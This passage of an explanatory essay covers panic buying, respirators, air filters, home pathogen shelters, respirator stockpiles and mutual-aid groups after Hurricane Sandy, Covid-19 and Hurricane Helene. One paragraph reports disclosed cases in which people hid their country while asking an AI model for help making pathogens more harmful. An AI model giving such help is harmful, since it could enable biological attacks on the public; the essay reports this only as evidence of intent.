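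Scares differ in how much they raise demand. During the 2009 swine flu outbreak, a British study cited by Smith and Thomas found that 20% of respondents had bought supplies in preparation. If 20% of households had each bought three extra days of food in the same week, that week's total demand for food would have risen by less than 9%.

The Colonial Pipeline shutdown is a closer parallel to an AI-enabled attack because a cyberattack started it. On 7 May 2021 criminals attacked the pipeline company's office computers. The company shut the pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, as a precaution and restarted it on 12 May. Filling stations could have managed for some of that time on fuel in their tanks and nearby depots.

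Drivers bought more petrol straight away. GasBuddy, a company that tracks fuel prices, estimated that demand on Monday 10 May was 20% higher than a week earlier across the country and about 40% higher in five south-eastern states. It also estimated that, at the worst point, around 70% of stations in North Carolina had no petrol. These estimates come from the company's own data and its app users, not an official count.

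A car's tank works like a small household store. Suppose a full tank lasts two weeks and drivers normally refill when it is a quarter full. Tanks are then five-eighths full on average. If every driver topped up at once, stations would have to supply three-eighths of a tank per car, more than five days of normal sales. This would barely increase the total distance the cars could travel, because it would only move fuel from the stations' tanks to the drivers'.

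The pipeline shutdown and surge buying both contributed to the shortage. Some stations ran dry even in Florida, which receives most of its fuel by sea, and this suggests that surge buying emptied them. Stations elsewhere took days to recover after the pipeline restarted. A short attack can therefore cause a longer shortage if enough people respond to the news by buying fuel at the same time, and attackers need no skill to trigger that buying.

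### The rush of November 2026

Several conditions for a surge in buying were present in the autumn of 2026. Hacked freezers, grounded flights and bank failures were in the news within a few weeks of one another, and European governments were telling households to store supplies. Byron Walker, the founder of the retailer Survival Frog, reported the 450% rise in its sales. Read literally, the figure means the company sold five and a half times as much as before. Walker also told Lotz that competitors saw similar trends. Food, including tinned meat, sold best, followed by radios, solar generators, battery packs and water filters.

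No outsider appears to have checked these figures, and Walker has an obvious interest in describing a boom. They are still believable, because a specialist shop starts with few customers and most of its recent customers were new. But they are a very poor guide to the country's food supply, because Survival Frog could sell five times as much freeze-dried stew without a noticeable effect on ordinary supermarkets.

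Evidence about larger shops is thinner. Lotz describes reports of surging sales of rice, tinned goods and water at the bulk retailer Costco, based partly on analysts' views and a shopper's video. Diaz also reports that people were stocking up on food, water, radios and survival kits. Neither reports bare shelves like those of March 2020. In Britain, YouGov found that almost a quarter of the public had bought something for a stockpile in the past month. If each of them had bought three extra days' food, demand that month would have risen by about 2.5%, which is less than the increase supermarkets deal with before Christmas.

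Official advice may have caused some of the buying. Walker attributed it to the British and European campaigns and to a Pentagon plan for military bases to operate for 90 days without civilian services. Modern Scot reports that in Brazil, a recommendation to keep a 72-hour kit alarmed so many people that the federal government had to explain on 7 November that no catastrophe was imminent. If every home in a country had no stores and bought three days of supplies on top of its usual shopping in the week after such an announcement, demand that week would be about 1.4 times normal.

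This is a reason to give the advice in quiet months rather than withhold it. Lahbib told Sofia Paftounou of the Greek news site iefimerida (2026) that 72-hour kits were "the antidote to panic". That is plausible, since a family with water at home has less reason to queue for it, but nobody has shown that places with better-stocked homes have less panic buying. In November, by contrast, the US vice president, JD Vance, said that friends who asked whether to stock up on food and water did not need to, because the government saw no crisis coming. He may have helped keep shoppers calm that week, but buying is cheapest and least harmful when nobody sees a crisis coming.

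## Preparing for pandemics with respirators, clean air and isolation

In a pandemic, a family may need stored food even when the power and water are on and the supermarket is well stocked, because other shoppers could be infectious. Respirators and air filters reduce the risk from contact the family can't avoid, such as working a shift or living with a sick child.

With two weeks of food at home, a household that normally shops twice a week can cut its trips from four a fortnight to one, or to none during the worst fortnight. It can also stay in while somebody is ill, which protects the neighbours. But food alone can't keep most families isolated for a whole pandemic. Britain began mass vaccination against Covid-19 in December 2020, nearly a year after the first reports of the disease, and few homes hold a year's food. An adult who still goes out to work can also infect the rest of the family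 through the air they share at home.

### Dose, fit and protection factor

A respirator is a mask that seals against the face, so the wearer breathes through a filter. A surgical mask fits loosely, so much of the air goes around the edges. The protection factor, F, is the concentration of particles outside the mask divided by the concentration inside. With a factor of 10, the wearer breathes in a tenth of the particles they would without a mask.

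A smaller dose means a lower chance of infection, but the two don't fall in step. A simple model gives the chance as

P = 1 − e^(−d/F)

where d is the dose the person would inhale without protection, in units chosen so that a dose of 1 infects 63% of people.

| Exposure | No respirator | F = 10 | F = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (d = 0.1) | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Heavy (d = 5) | 99% | 39% | 5% |

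Cutting the inhaled dose by a factor of 10 removes about 90% of the infection risk in a light exposure but only 60% in a heavy one, such as nursing a patient for hours in a small room.

Fit usually matters more than the filter. If 5% of the air leaks in around the edge, the protection factor can't exceed 20, however good the filter is. Reusable respirators need a clean-shaven face without piercings, jewellery or heavy make-up under the seal, according to the National Academies' *Reusable Elastomeric Respirators in Health Care* (2019), and even a scar or a deep crease can cause a leak. Employers check the seal with a fit test, which measures leakage on one person wearing one model, but few households have access to fit tests. *You Should Get a Reusable Mask* (Kaufman, 2025) urges people to buy a respirator before they need it. In May 2025, Kaufman invited people to an evening in Somerville,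 Massachusetts, to find out which models fit their faces.

Protection also depends on how consistently people wear their masks. Someone who wears a respirator with a protection factor of 100 for 90% of the time they are exposed, but removes it for lunch in a shared canteen, still inhales about 11% of the unprotected dose. With a mask that has a factor of 10 and stays on throughout, they would inhale 10%.

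### Disposable and reusable respirators

The usual disposable respirator in the United States is the N95, whose filter stops at least 95% of test particles. The main reusable type is the elastomeric half-face respirator, a rubber or silicone facepiece with replaceable filters. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity work at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, compares the protection and cost of the two in *The Four Pillars* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* gives figures on how long they last.

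| | Disposable N95 | Reusable half-face respirator |
|---|---|---|
| Protection factor, *The Four Pillars* | About 10–100 | About 100 to over 1,000 |
| Factor assumed in US workplace rules | 10 | 10 |
| Price | About $0.50–1 | $20–80 |
| Working life | About a shift, longer with more leakage | Thousands of shifts, with new filters |
| Shelf life | About 5 years | About 10 years, filters 5 |

The two rows on protection differ because the workplace figure cautiously allows for masks that slip and workers who talk, sweat and turn their heads. US rules require a half-face respirator to reach a fit factor of 100 in a fit test, but assign it a protection factor of only 10 on the job. A household that has never done a fit test is safer planning on the lower number.

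Reusable respirators are cheaper in a long epidemic. At a dollar a day, disposables cost about $180 per person over six months. *The Four Pillars* puts the life of a set of filters at six months, so one $40 respirator could cover the same period. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that a stock of reusables also takes up only about 1.5% of the warehouse space of an equivalent stock of N95s, and saving space matters just as much in a small flat. For two or three trips to the shops, a few disposables are cheaper and easier to wear.

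Owners of reusable respirators have to clean them, and many people find them uncomfortable or hard to talk through. Older models let exhaled breath out through an unfiltered valve, so they protect the wearer but not people nearby. Newer ones filter in both directions. If two people each wear a mask with a protection factor of 100 in both directions, the dose passing between them falls by a factor of 10,000, and Snyder-Beattie thinks this might stop even the most contagious disease from spreading between people. That calculation assumes that both masks fit and both people keep them on.

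### Cleaning the air in a room

People can't sleep in respirators for months, so air filters are most useful at home. In a room where the air mixes evenly, the steady concentration of particles from a sick person is inversely proportional to the number of clean air changes per hour. If draughts and the settling of particles are equivalent to one change an hour and a purifier adds five, the concentration falls to a sixth of what it would be without the purifier. A second identical purifier would reduce it to an eleventh. Someone sitting close to the patient benefits less because they inhale the patient's breath before it reaches the filter.

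*Could a cheap, DIY air filter help rid your home of viruses?* (Thompson, 2023) reports that a cube-shaped air filter made from $60 of hardware-shop parts outperformed expensive commercial purifiers in a US Environmental Protection Agency test chamber. Ten- and eleven-year-olds in Connecticut had built one of the cubes.

A chamber test measures how fast a machine removes particles, but not how much other people inhale. CDC's *The Effectiveness of DIY Air Filtration Units* describes how government researchers measured inhaled exposure in a mock classroom, using one machine that exhaled particles and three that breathed in. Home-built filters cut exposure by up to 73%, but the result depended heavily on their design and placement. This is good evidence that the filters reduce dose, but it can't show how many infections they would prevent in a family that also eats together.

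### A pressurised shelter at home

A few people want much more protection than a purifier can give, mainly because of mirror bacteria. Nobody has made these hypothetical organisms, but human immune systems might fail to recognise them, and they could persist in soil, water and dust. If they spread outdoors, avoiding other people would no longer be enough, because the air could be dangerous.

*A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000* describes a plastic tent that a fan inflates with filtered air. The pressure inside is slightly higher than outside, so air flows out through any small hole rather than in. The designer, who had started a company to sell such shelters, calculated that four people each breathing 40 cubic metres of air a day would use about 58,000 cubic metres in a year, and rounded this up to 100,000. The design assumes that each cubic metre of outdoor air contains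 ten million bacteria. To keep the chance of any getting in to 1%, the filters must let through no more than one in 10¹⁴, a "14-log" reduction.

Materials for a larger version for six people cost $46,400, or $7,733 per person. This includes equipment for living in the shelter and going outside, but not labour, design or company overheads.

There is better evidence for the filters than for the rest of the shelter. At Los Alamos, a US government laboratory, researchers tested plutonium dust filters in series and found an average reduction of 12 logs and a worst case of 10. The shelter needs filters 10,000 times better than that worst case. Adding more filters to the series may achieve this, but that is an extrapolation. Nobody had tested the tent itself at anything near that level. The designer relied on a cleanroom engineer's opinion and a calculation of how particles drift through small holes.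 The calculation did not properly account for turbulence.

Getting in and out of the tent is harder still, because every door opening is a risk. A gust of wind can push air through a gap against the pressure of the fan, so the tent has to stand inside a garage, barn or large room. For one hour outdoors, the design calls for a ten-million-fold reduction in exposure, but the best suit the designer found gives a little over 50,000-fold. Tunnels filled with disinfectant vapour might make up the difference, though this too is untested.

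The shelter also needs constant power, because the tent loses pressure and fresh air if the fan stops. Batteries can cover a short power cut. By one enthusiast's estimate, a 1,280 watt-hour battery could run an efficient purifier for almost 13 days on a low setting or under two days at full speed, but the low setting might not produce enough pressure. A real shelter would also need a stronger flow than the 40 cubic metres per person in the calculation, which would leave the air at about 1% carbon dioxide, twice the usual workplace limit.

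Waste has to go out through an airlock or pile up indoors. Six people would eat more than a tonne of dry food in a year, and the designer recommends drawing water from a deep, old aquifer, which isn't possible in most flats. The designer expects isolation for months or years to be far harder to bear than the Covid-19 lockdowns, and sees the shelter as a way to stay alive while other people make the outdoors safe again. If they can't, the shelter will do little more than keep the family alive for longer.

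Converting an existing home is cheaper but less advanced. *Sealing my House Against Pathogens* describes chillphysicsenjoyer's attempt to pressurise a British flat without the planning permission needed to cut a hole in the window. Tape wouldn't stick to the brick. Rigid insulation foam was easier to cut and fit, but chillphysicsenjoyer had not yet sealed it to the wall or installed a fan, and published no measurements. In informal tests elsewhere, biosecurity researchers using tape and towels cut levels of the hardest-to-filter particles about thirtyfold. They want a method that lets untrained households achieve a thousandfold reduction for at least a week. MATS, a research training programme, lists a project to look for flaws in such methods. Until somebody publishes a tested method, a household is better off with a purifier and a respirator that fits.

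### Protecting owners and slowing an epidemic

A respirator can greatly help its owner while doing little for everybody else. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects, and R₀ is its value when nobody has immunity or protection. If a share c of the population has equipment that cuts their risk of infection by e, then

R = R₀(1 − ce)

Suppose R₀ is 3, one person in ten owns a respirator, and the respirator cuts that person's risk by 90%. R falls only to 3 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.9) = 2.73. The epidemic still grows quickly and takes about 9% longer to reach any given size. More than 74% of people would have to use these respirators to bring R below 1.

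Better masks for the same owners would barely change this. Even if the equipment were perfect, R would still be 2.7, because nine in ten people would be as exposed as before. Filtering the air the owners exhale also adds little, because few of them become infected.

The gap is larger over the whole epidemic. In a standard model in which people mix at random and nobody changes their behaviour, a disease with an R₀ of 3 infects 94% of the population. If one person in ten is protected by a respirator, the disease infects 92% of people without respirators and 23% of those with them. The owners do worse than a 90% cut suggests because they face the risk repeatedly throughout the epidemic.

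A pandemic stockpiler can therefore have a very good reason to own a respirator, but can't claim that it protects the town. Real epidemics are less bleak than this model because frightened people stay at home, although somebody still has to run the waterworks.

### The same respirators for essential workers

Workers who can't stay at home meet more people, so they are more likely to catch a disease and pass it on. If a tenth of the population has three times as many contacts as everyone else, giving those people the respirators reduces R from 3 to 1.65, compared with 2.73 if the same number go to people at random. Each of these workers counts nine times as much in the calculation because they are three times as likely to catch the disease and, once infected, pass it to three times as many people. The figures assume that the workers are protected in every contact, including at home and in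 the canteen, so the real difference would be smaller.

Households also depend on these workers. The US government plans for up to 40% of workers to be absent in an extreme pandemic, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A water company that loses that many operators may have to cut services to homes where everybody is well. A respirator that keeps one operator at work could protect the supply to thousands of people, while one in a retired couple's cupboard protects at most one of them at a time. This is a reason to give the next respirator to an operator, but not for the couple to give theirs up. A respirator that an operator keeps at home can also protect them at work.

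*The Four Pillars* estimates that 12 to 45 million Americans do essential work outside the home, while the Federation of American Scientists uses a figure of about 50 million. In 2022 the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies, held about 540 million N95s. If 50 million workers each used one a day, the supply would last less than 11 days.

### Whether AI makes engineered pandemics more likely

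*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which people hid which country they were in while asking its model Claude for help making pathogens or toxins more harmful. The cases are evidence of intent, but they don't show that anybody succeeded or that Claude gave them anything they couldn't have found elsewhere.

Scientists have recently used AI to produce new viruses (Guerra, 2026), which is a more direct warning. Guerra's article, *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building several layers of defence while there is still time. A Google DeepMind researcher quoted in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) said that information AI uses to make a vaccine could also help create a weapon. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) adds that safeguards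 are hard to design when nobody knows how some AI systems will behave.

Experts disagree about how much this raises the risk. Coefficient Giving opened a call for biosecurity projects in 2026 partly because it thinks AI could make it easier for malicious people to obtain new biological weapons. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports similar warnings from the heads of AI companies, but adds that quite a few scientists consider present safeguards sufficient. In *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, 2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina suspects that the truth about the industry's gravest warnings is somewhere between real danger and hype. She also wants disease surveillance to keep pace with what AI makes possible. Some forecasters have a commercial interest, such as Ulrik Horn, the founder of the shelter company Fønix, who expects AI to be able to create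 mirror life within five to ten years, according to Holistic News.

AI probably raises the risk of a pandemic by making specialist knowledge available to more people, but no public evidence to early December 2026 links it to an outbreak. A household doesn't have to settle AI's role before preparing, because a respirator works the same way whether an airborne virus came from a bat or a laboratory. Extrapolating from past epidemics, the Federation of American Scientists gives a 4% to 11% or higher chance of another pandemic within 20 years.

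### Proposals for household and public stockpiles

Kaufman uses a deliberately rough estimate to argue that households should buy respirators. Covid-19 killed about 0.2% of the world's people and the 1918 flu about 2.5%, which suggests an annual chance of dying in a pandemic of perhaps 0.02%. Kaufman assumes that a good reusable respirator, at $30 to $60, would halve this risk, although its rated efficiency is above 99%. If respirators last ten years, that is one death avoided for every 1,000 owners, or $60,000 per life saved at the higher price, not counting replacement filters. Even if this overstates the benefit tenfold, the cost is $600,000 per life saved, far less than governments commonly spend to prevent a death. The weakest assumption is that owners would otherwise have no respirator. If shops still had some when the pandemic began, buying early would help much less.

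Public proposals focus on workers. In *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk in Emergencies* (2025), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security points out that most respirators in the national stockpile are foreign-made disposables and that manufacturers can take months to increase supply. The center argued for reusable respirators again in April 2025, saying that one can replace hundreds of disposables. Both papers follow a 2024 report in which the center called for a federal reserve of respirators large enough to protect essential workers.

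The Federation of American Scientists would instead keep the respirators in workplaces, with at least one for each critical employee, at around $3 per person a year. Workers could then have them on the first morning, without waiting for delivery from a federal warehouse. But US employers normally have to arrange medical checks and fit tests before handing out respirators, so the Federation asks regulators to say in advance when they would relax those rules. Relaxing them would save days, but more masks would leak. The Federation would also have FEMA encourage the public to add reusable respirators to their emergency kits.

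*The Four Pillars* sets a target for most of the world's critical workers to have a respirator within 24 hours. Snyder-Beattie thinks the United States could reach it by the end of 2027 with 30 million respirators for less than $500 million. That is under $17 each, less than the usual $20 to $80 he cites, so the plan depends on large orders lowering the price. Some overseas manufacturers already claim to produce them for less than $5. In 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for clean air and protective equipment that could reach many people. One group it funds, ProEquip, is working on a stockpile for American essential workers.

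Stockpiles also need maintenance for decades. BlueDot Impact's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* proposes a two- to three-year campaign to persuade one government to keep enough respirators for a six-month pandemic and to use and replace them continually. Unused stock expires, and American states have been discarding equipment they bought in 2020. The Federation of American Scientists' *Masks via Mail* proposes posting N95s from the federal reserve to every American home. This would help families who can't afford a $40 respirator, provided the postal service is still running and the masks arrive before the disease does.

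### What happened to private masks during Covid-19

Some people and organisations already had respirators when Covid-19 arrived, including pandemic stockpilers, builders, and Californians who had bought them for wildfire smoke. Facebook gave away an emergency reserve of 720,000 masks it had bought because of the fires. Washington National Cathedral found several thousand N95s in its crypt, left over from the bird flu scare of the mid-2000s, and donated about 5,000 to two hospitals. A volunteer group called Mask Match asked people with spare masks to post them to health workers.

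These gifts were small compared with the need. Facebook's reserve came to one mask for every 25 American health workers. Most well-documented donations came from companies and institutions, not households. Direct Relief's *Thousands of Advanced Respirators Reach Health Workers* (2020) describes 3M's gift of almost 6,000 powered respirators. The manufacturer MSA gave 300 reusable respirators to a New York volunteer group, according to the International Fire and Safety Journal's *MSA Safety donate 300 half-mask respirators to COVID Courage*. Nobody seems to have counted the masks in American homes before the pandemic, or how many reached a hospital, so it is impossible to judge how generous preppers and pandemic stockpilers were.

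Hospitals were badly short of respirators. AMSUS, an association of federal health professionals, quotes an estimate that the US would need up to 7.41 billion in six months if staff changed them between patients. Acute-care hospitals had only about 60 million in 2012. The federal government released 85.1 million N95s during the 2009 flu pandemic, according to the National Academies, and never fully replaced them. In an investigation into the deaths of American health workers, reported by McKnight's, dozens of relatives and colleagues raised concerns about inadequate protective equipment. Small clinics struggled to buy equipment because suppliers wanted large orders. Project N95 (2021), a volunteer-run nonprofit, let them buy vetted equipment in small quantities.

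Hoarding made the shortage worse, but probably did not cause most of it. If one in ten American households had bought a box of 20 respirators in early 2020, they would have taken 260 million. That is more than four times what hospitals held in 2012, and enough to empty distributors' shelves in the first weeks. But it is only 3.5% of the six-month estimate, so hospitals would still have run short by the summer. Dealers hoarded too. In one Brooklyn case, federal agents seized about 192,000 N95s and sent them to health workers in New York and New Jersey.

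As with food, whether stockpiling respirators deprives others depends mostly on when people buy them. A box bought in March 2020 may have come from a nurse's supply, unlike one bought in 2018. People who bought early could also give some away, although hospitals couldn't always use what they received. Even official supplies caused problems in 2009, when hospitals got models their staff had not trained with or been fit-tested for, according to *NIOSH Looks to Expand Use of Elastomeric Respirators*. A used reusable respirator is especially hard to give away because it needs cleaning and has to fit the new wearer. But an owner who wears it for six months may leave as many as 180 disposables for other people.

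## How mutual-aid groups form, deliver help and fade

Spare masks or water help another household only if somebody knows who needs them and can deliver them. Mutual-aid groups do this, often with people who had no plans to help a week earlier. The best-documented example is Occupy Sandy, which volunteers started in New York after Hurricane Sandy struck on 29 October 2012.

The US Department of Homeland Security, which oversees FEMA, commissioned a study of Occupy Sandy so that officials could learn to work with similar groups. The study, *The Resilient Social Network* (Ambinder, Jennings and colleagues, 2013), used interviews with members and relief agencies, the group's meeting notes and visits to damaged areas. The research ran from June to August 2013, according to Episcopal News Service's *Federal government studies Occupy Sandy movement* (2014), so interviewees were recalling events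 from at least seven months earlier.

### Existing ties and a first meeting place

Occupy Sandy grew out of Occupy Wall Street, a protest movement against income inequality that had camped in a Manhattan park the year before. On the night of the storm, a few members texted each other about how to help. Before sunrise they drove food to Red Hook, a badly damaged part of Brooklyn, and asked people what they needed. That evening they did the same in the Rockaways, a peninsula in Queens. They hoped to raise a few hundred dollars or find perhaps 40 volunteers.

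They saved days because they already had one another's phone numbers, websites with an audience and experience of organising crowds. Donations and volunteers overwhelmed the Red Hook sites within two days of the storm, so they quickly needed more space. A Brooklyn pastor who liked the movement let them use St Jacobi church, which had a large kitchen and a hall. On 3 November they opened a second large base, or hub, at another church, and smaller ones soon followed in the Rockaways, Coney Island and Staten Island. Members didn't need the group's approval to open a hub. If they saw enough need in an area, they could ask a church or shop for space and start one.

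ANHD's *Social Resiliency and Superstorm Sandy* describes how other New Yorkers sought help from local organisations that they trusted but that had never expected to do disaster work. Bill de Blasio, then the city's Public Advocate, reported that New York was unprepared for a storm of Sandy's size and that non-profits and religious groups did far more than their usual work.

Strong ties help mutual-aid groups form but are not essential. When Britain went into its first Covid-19 lockdown in March 2020, thousands of groups formed within weeks, many of them covering a single village or street. *More Than a COVID-19 Response* (Fernandes-Jesus, Mao and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 32 organisers, nine of whom had never volunteered or organised anything similar. Many groups first met in a WhatsApp chat.

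### Finding out what people need

Occupy Sandy found many needs by knocking on doors. One volunteer, a former managing director at the investment bank Merrill Lynch, described travelling to Brighton Beach in a van, splitting into groups of four and writing residents' answers on worksheets. If a resident mentioned that no supermarket near their block was open, Occupy Sandy knew to send food there.

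The volunteers focused on people they thought official agencies would miss, including public housing tenants, older and disabled people, and undocumented migrants. Some of them avoid anyone in uniform. Ambinder and colleagues cite a study in which 78% of immigrants in the New York area's disaster zones had not applied for disaster relief.

Agencies had more staff and money but struggled to find people. FEMA's phone lines received more than 235,000 call attempts on 3 November, and about 38% of them reached a recording that told callers to use a website or try again later, both of which were difficult without power. The City of New York's *A Stronger, More Resilient New York* reports that legal and technical barriers stopped some city departments from sharing client lists, which slowed the search for vulnerable residents.

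Volunteers also missed people. Three weeks after the storm, an organiser in Far Rockaway told a meeting that deliveries to a public housing project with about 10,000 official residents had been "hit-or-miss". Some flats still had no heat or electricity, and she knew of flats where 14 people were living.

Some people want companionship rather than supplies. *‘All together now’* (Cocking, Vestergren and colleagues, 2023) describes a volunteer who put leaflets through his neighbours' doors during the first lockdown because he knew many people would not see offers of help on Facebook. Three people phoned the next day to say they were fine, but two of them were interested in companionship.

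### Matching volunteers and goods

Established charities may require training, background checks and a minimum commitment before a volunteer can start. At Occupy Sandy's main hubs, the whole process took about 45 minutes. Newcomers wrote their names on tape, listed their skills and availability for a database, and heard a short talk on how to behave and why the group offered mutual aid instead of charity. Drivers and people going out to damaged homes received another briefing.

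About a week after Hurricane Sandy, Occupy Sandy had 700 volunteers and was serving around 20,000 meals a day. FEMA later estimated that 60,000 people had volunteered, more than four times as many as the American Red Cross deployed. In a statement a year after the storm, quoted in The Nation's *Occupy Sandy*, the group reported more than 50,000 volunteers, over 300,000 meals and over 1,000 homes treated for mould or other damage.

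These totals don't record how long anyone stayed. They average about six meals per volunteer, and although many people did other jobs, a large share probably helped only once or twice. At 20,000 meals a day, the group would have reached 300,000 meals in 15 days. The effort seems to have been a short burst of work by a very large crowd, with a much smaller number of regulars.

Donated goods were harder to manage than volunteers, because people gave what they had rather than what residents needed. A new volunteer noticed the piles of unwanted items and, without asking permission, set up a wedding gift registry on Amazon. Hubs told the volunteers what they were short of, the volunteers listed it, and people anywhere in the world could buy it for delivery to the church. The registry also stopped donors from buying more of an item than the group had requested. It had brought in $100,000 worth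 of supplies by 11 November and more than $700,000 a month after the storm. The group later set up registries with local shops, so donors' money also helped businesses in the damaged areas.

The group's records improved more slowly. Volunteers spent three days building an online document that could sort requests for supplies. By the third week they were using Sahana, free disaster-management software that logged each request, printed a delivery note and tracked whether the supplies arrived.

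A smaller group can use a simpler system. *How participation in Covid-19 mutual aid groups affects subjective well-being* (Mao, Drury and colleagues, 2021) describes the one at ACORN, a British anti-poverty organisation. People phoned a hotline, a volunteer entered the request on a shared spreadsheet, and anyone who was free could take it on. ACORN's groups had helped more than 1,000 households by 7 April 2020.

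Matching can also fail when there are too many volunteers. One British volunteer told Cocking and colleagues that members of a large online group received so many notifications that they became stressed and could not keep up. More than 750,000 people offered to help the National Health Service, but many never received a task. One volunteer who was given calls to make found that some of the people she phoned had not asked for help and were tired of being called.

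### Delivery and the correction of mistakes

Occupy Sandy's volunteers could carry things the last few hundred metres, including up the stairs of tower blocks. At one meeting, members described the Red Cross as their "lifeline for hot meals", because it cooked in bulk and they could deliver the food to people's doors. Other teams cleared mud and mould from homes, gave legal advice and found rooms for people who had lost their homes. Doctors from two hospitals visited patients who could not leave home, delivering medicines and writing prescriptions. One member of the medical team admitted that working this way made it hard to be sure the right drug reached the right patient.

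Nobody in Occupy Sandy could give orders, so members corrected mistakes by trying something else. If two methods worked, they kept the better one. The gift registry began as one such correction, which a manager might have taken a week to approve.

The same freedom allowed other mistakes. A member who presented herself as a microbiologist gave advice about mould before others learned that she had not finished college. Some supplies went missing. If a volunteer promised to come back and didn't, the resident had nobody to complain to. Volunteers also entered damaged buildings and did other legally risky work. A FEMA official called this "foolish exuberance" and thought the volunteers were lucky that nobody had sued.

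Occupy Sandy had raised almost $1.38 million by July 2013 but had allocated less than half of it to recovery projects, while many residents were still living in unsafe homes. Each project needed approval from 85% of the people at a funding meeting, and none received more than $10,000. These rules made theft or favouritism less likely but delayed repairs.

Informal organisation therefore better suits jobs where volunteers can quickly notice and fix their mistakes. Volunteers who take sandwiches to the wrong street find out within an hour and can go to the next one. A mistake with medicine, mould or a damaged wall may stay hidden until it hurts somebody, so a group needs qualified people to check that work however urgent it seems.

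Ambinder and colleagues attribute much of Occupy Sandy's speed to its lack of hierarchy, but they studied no other group. Team Rubicon, a disaster charity run by military veterans, has a normal chain of command and organised about 5,000 civilian volunteers in Far Rockaway after the same storm. Speed may have depended more on letting people start work immediately than on having no leaders.

### Relations with relief agencies

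In early November 2012, a stranger joined a private conference call between New York's relief organisations and introduced themselves as "Occupy". An official on the call remembered that everyone became guarded. FEMA staff asked their superiors whether they could talk to the group, and the superiors said yes, provided its members weren't breaking the law. A Red Cross volunteer coordinator was told not to work with the group because of its link to the Occupy protests.

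People working in the same streets were often more practical. A FEMA official spent five hours explaining to Occupy members what the law allowed the agency to provide, and also supplied N95 masks and protective suits for work on mouldy houses. Common Dreams' *Light After the Storm* (2012) mentions reports of soldiers giving their own supplies to the volunteers, who knew better where to take them. The Nation's *Occupy Sandy Efforts Highlight Need for Solidarity, Not Charity* describes FEMA staff and police officers joining the volunteers in a chant, but it also includes a volunteer's complaint that she had not seen a single Red Cross worker. She could see only a small part of the Red Cross's work, so her complaint is better evidence about the places she visited than about the whole organisation.

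Formal partnerships with Occupy Sandy were harder to arrange. The president of one New York relief organisation had worked happily with individual members but would never sign an agreement with the group, because nobody could guarantee that it would keep one. However, the head of a national association of relief groups would have welcomed Occupy Sandy as a member. Planners have the same difficulty making formal agreements with preppers.

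Some activists distrusted the government's interest. Truthout's *Homeland Security Study Praises Occupy Sandy, With Murky Intentions* questioned whether officials were praising the group to undermine it. Films for Action (2014) said many activists were taken aback by the praise, but considered the government's study an unusually useful guide to how the network functioned.

Some British organisers received grants, information or useful contacts from local councils, while others complained of too many rules and too little practical help. Most of those who described a good relationship with their council had been councillors or had belonged to an established organisation. An emergency planner could help the rest by giving every new group the name of one official to call.

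### Why volunteers leave

Ten months after Sandy, about 30 to 40 people were still active in Occupy Sandy each day, less than 0.1% of the 60,000 who had volunteered. Demand for emergency help had fallen, and members had turned to longer-term projects such as after-school programmes. Some had taken jobs with FEMA or the Red Cross. Others passed on what they had learned by helping to start a relief group after floods in Boulder, Colorado, in September 2013. That group's database grew from 500 people to more than 1,500 in a week.

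Fernandes-Jesus and colleagues interviewed organisers from 29 British mutual-aid groups between September 2020 and January 2021. The organisers thought their groups had lasted because they worked close to home, kept in regular contact, shared the work fairly and looked after members who were struggling. Twenty-three also valued alliances with food banks, charities and other groups, which could lend a van or manage a grant.

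Twenty-two described an immense workload, especially in the first lockdown. One organiser recalled working 12-hour days, seven days a week, for the first six or seven weeks. She and a colleague then each appointed a deputy, which she called the second-best thing they ever did. Groups also lost people as workplaces reopened and the government began to wind down furlough, its scheme for paying the wages of people who could not work. Premises that had been free because they were closed would soon have paying users again.

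In July and August 2020, Cocking and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had volunteered in south-east England. Those who had stopped did so because neighbours had started doing their own shopping again, or because they themselves had gone back to work or had children to look after, not because they no longer wanted to help. One group archived its online chat so that it could restart quickly. All 17 intended to help again if necessary, but the interviews took place before the next wave of infections, so we don't know how many did.

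Exhaustion matters more in the first study than in the second, probably because organisers had more to do than ordinary volunteers and spoke to researchers later in the pandemic. A group with plenty of willing helpers can therefore still collapse if two or three organisers burn out.

Volunteering may also make people feel better, which gives them a reason to continue. Mao and colleagues interviewed 11 ACORN volunteers in May and June 2020, who described more structure in their days, new friendships and a greater sense of control. Those who saw the work as political also said they felt empowered. But some felt stressed, were upset by what they saw or thought people were exploiting their generosity. The study didn't measure how the volunteers felt before they joined or compare them with people who didn't volunteer, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from volunteering.

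### What these studies show about recipients

All three British studies recruited people who gave help, and only four of Cocking and colleagues' 17 participants had also received any. The interviews therefore provide very little evidence about whether the shopping arrived on time, whether people felt able to ask for it, or how many asked and got nothing. Twenty-two of the 32 organisers expressed a strong sense of achievement, but they may not have known whom their groups missed. Organisers of successful groups were also more likely to answer the researchers' invitation, and groups in deprived areas were especially hard to reach.

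Ambinder and colleagues did not survey a representative sample of residents either. A better study would contact a random sample of households on the streets a group served, including those that never asked for help. It would record what each household needed, what arrived and who brought it.

The groups' most common job, delivering groceries, may have prevented infections as well as hunger, though the evidence is indirect. Fernandes-Jesus and colleagues cite surveys of more than 53,000 people in the UK, in which shopping for food was one of the main reasons people gave for breaking self-isolation. People whose neighbours left groceries on the doorstep no longer had that reason to go out.

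### Hurricane Helene in the mountains

Hurricane Helene reached Florida on 26 September 2024, and the next day floods and landslides devastated western North Carolina. Many mountain communities lost electricity, running water, mobile service and road access at the same time. In Asheville, the region's largest city, tap water was not safe to drink again until 18 November.

Mutual aid began there much as it had in New York. Volunteers gathered at places they already knew, including Firestorm Books, a co-operative bookshop with links to activist groups. They brought non-drinking water to older people and others who could not flush their toilets. A team of mule handlers carried supplies up to isolated homes where the roads were gone.

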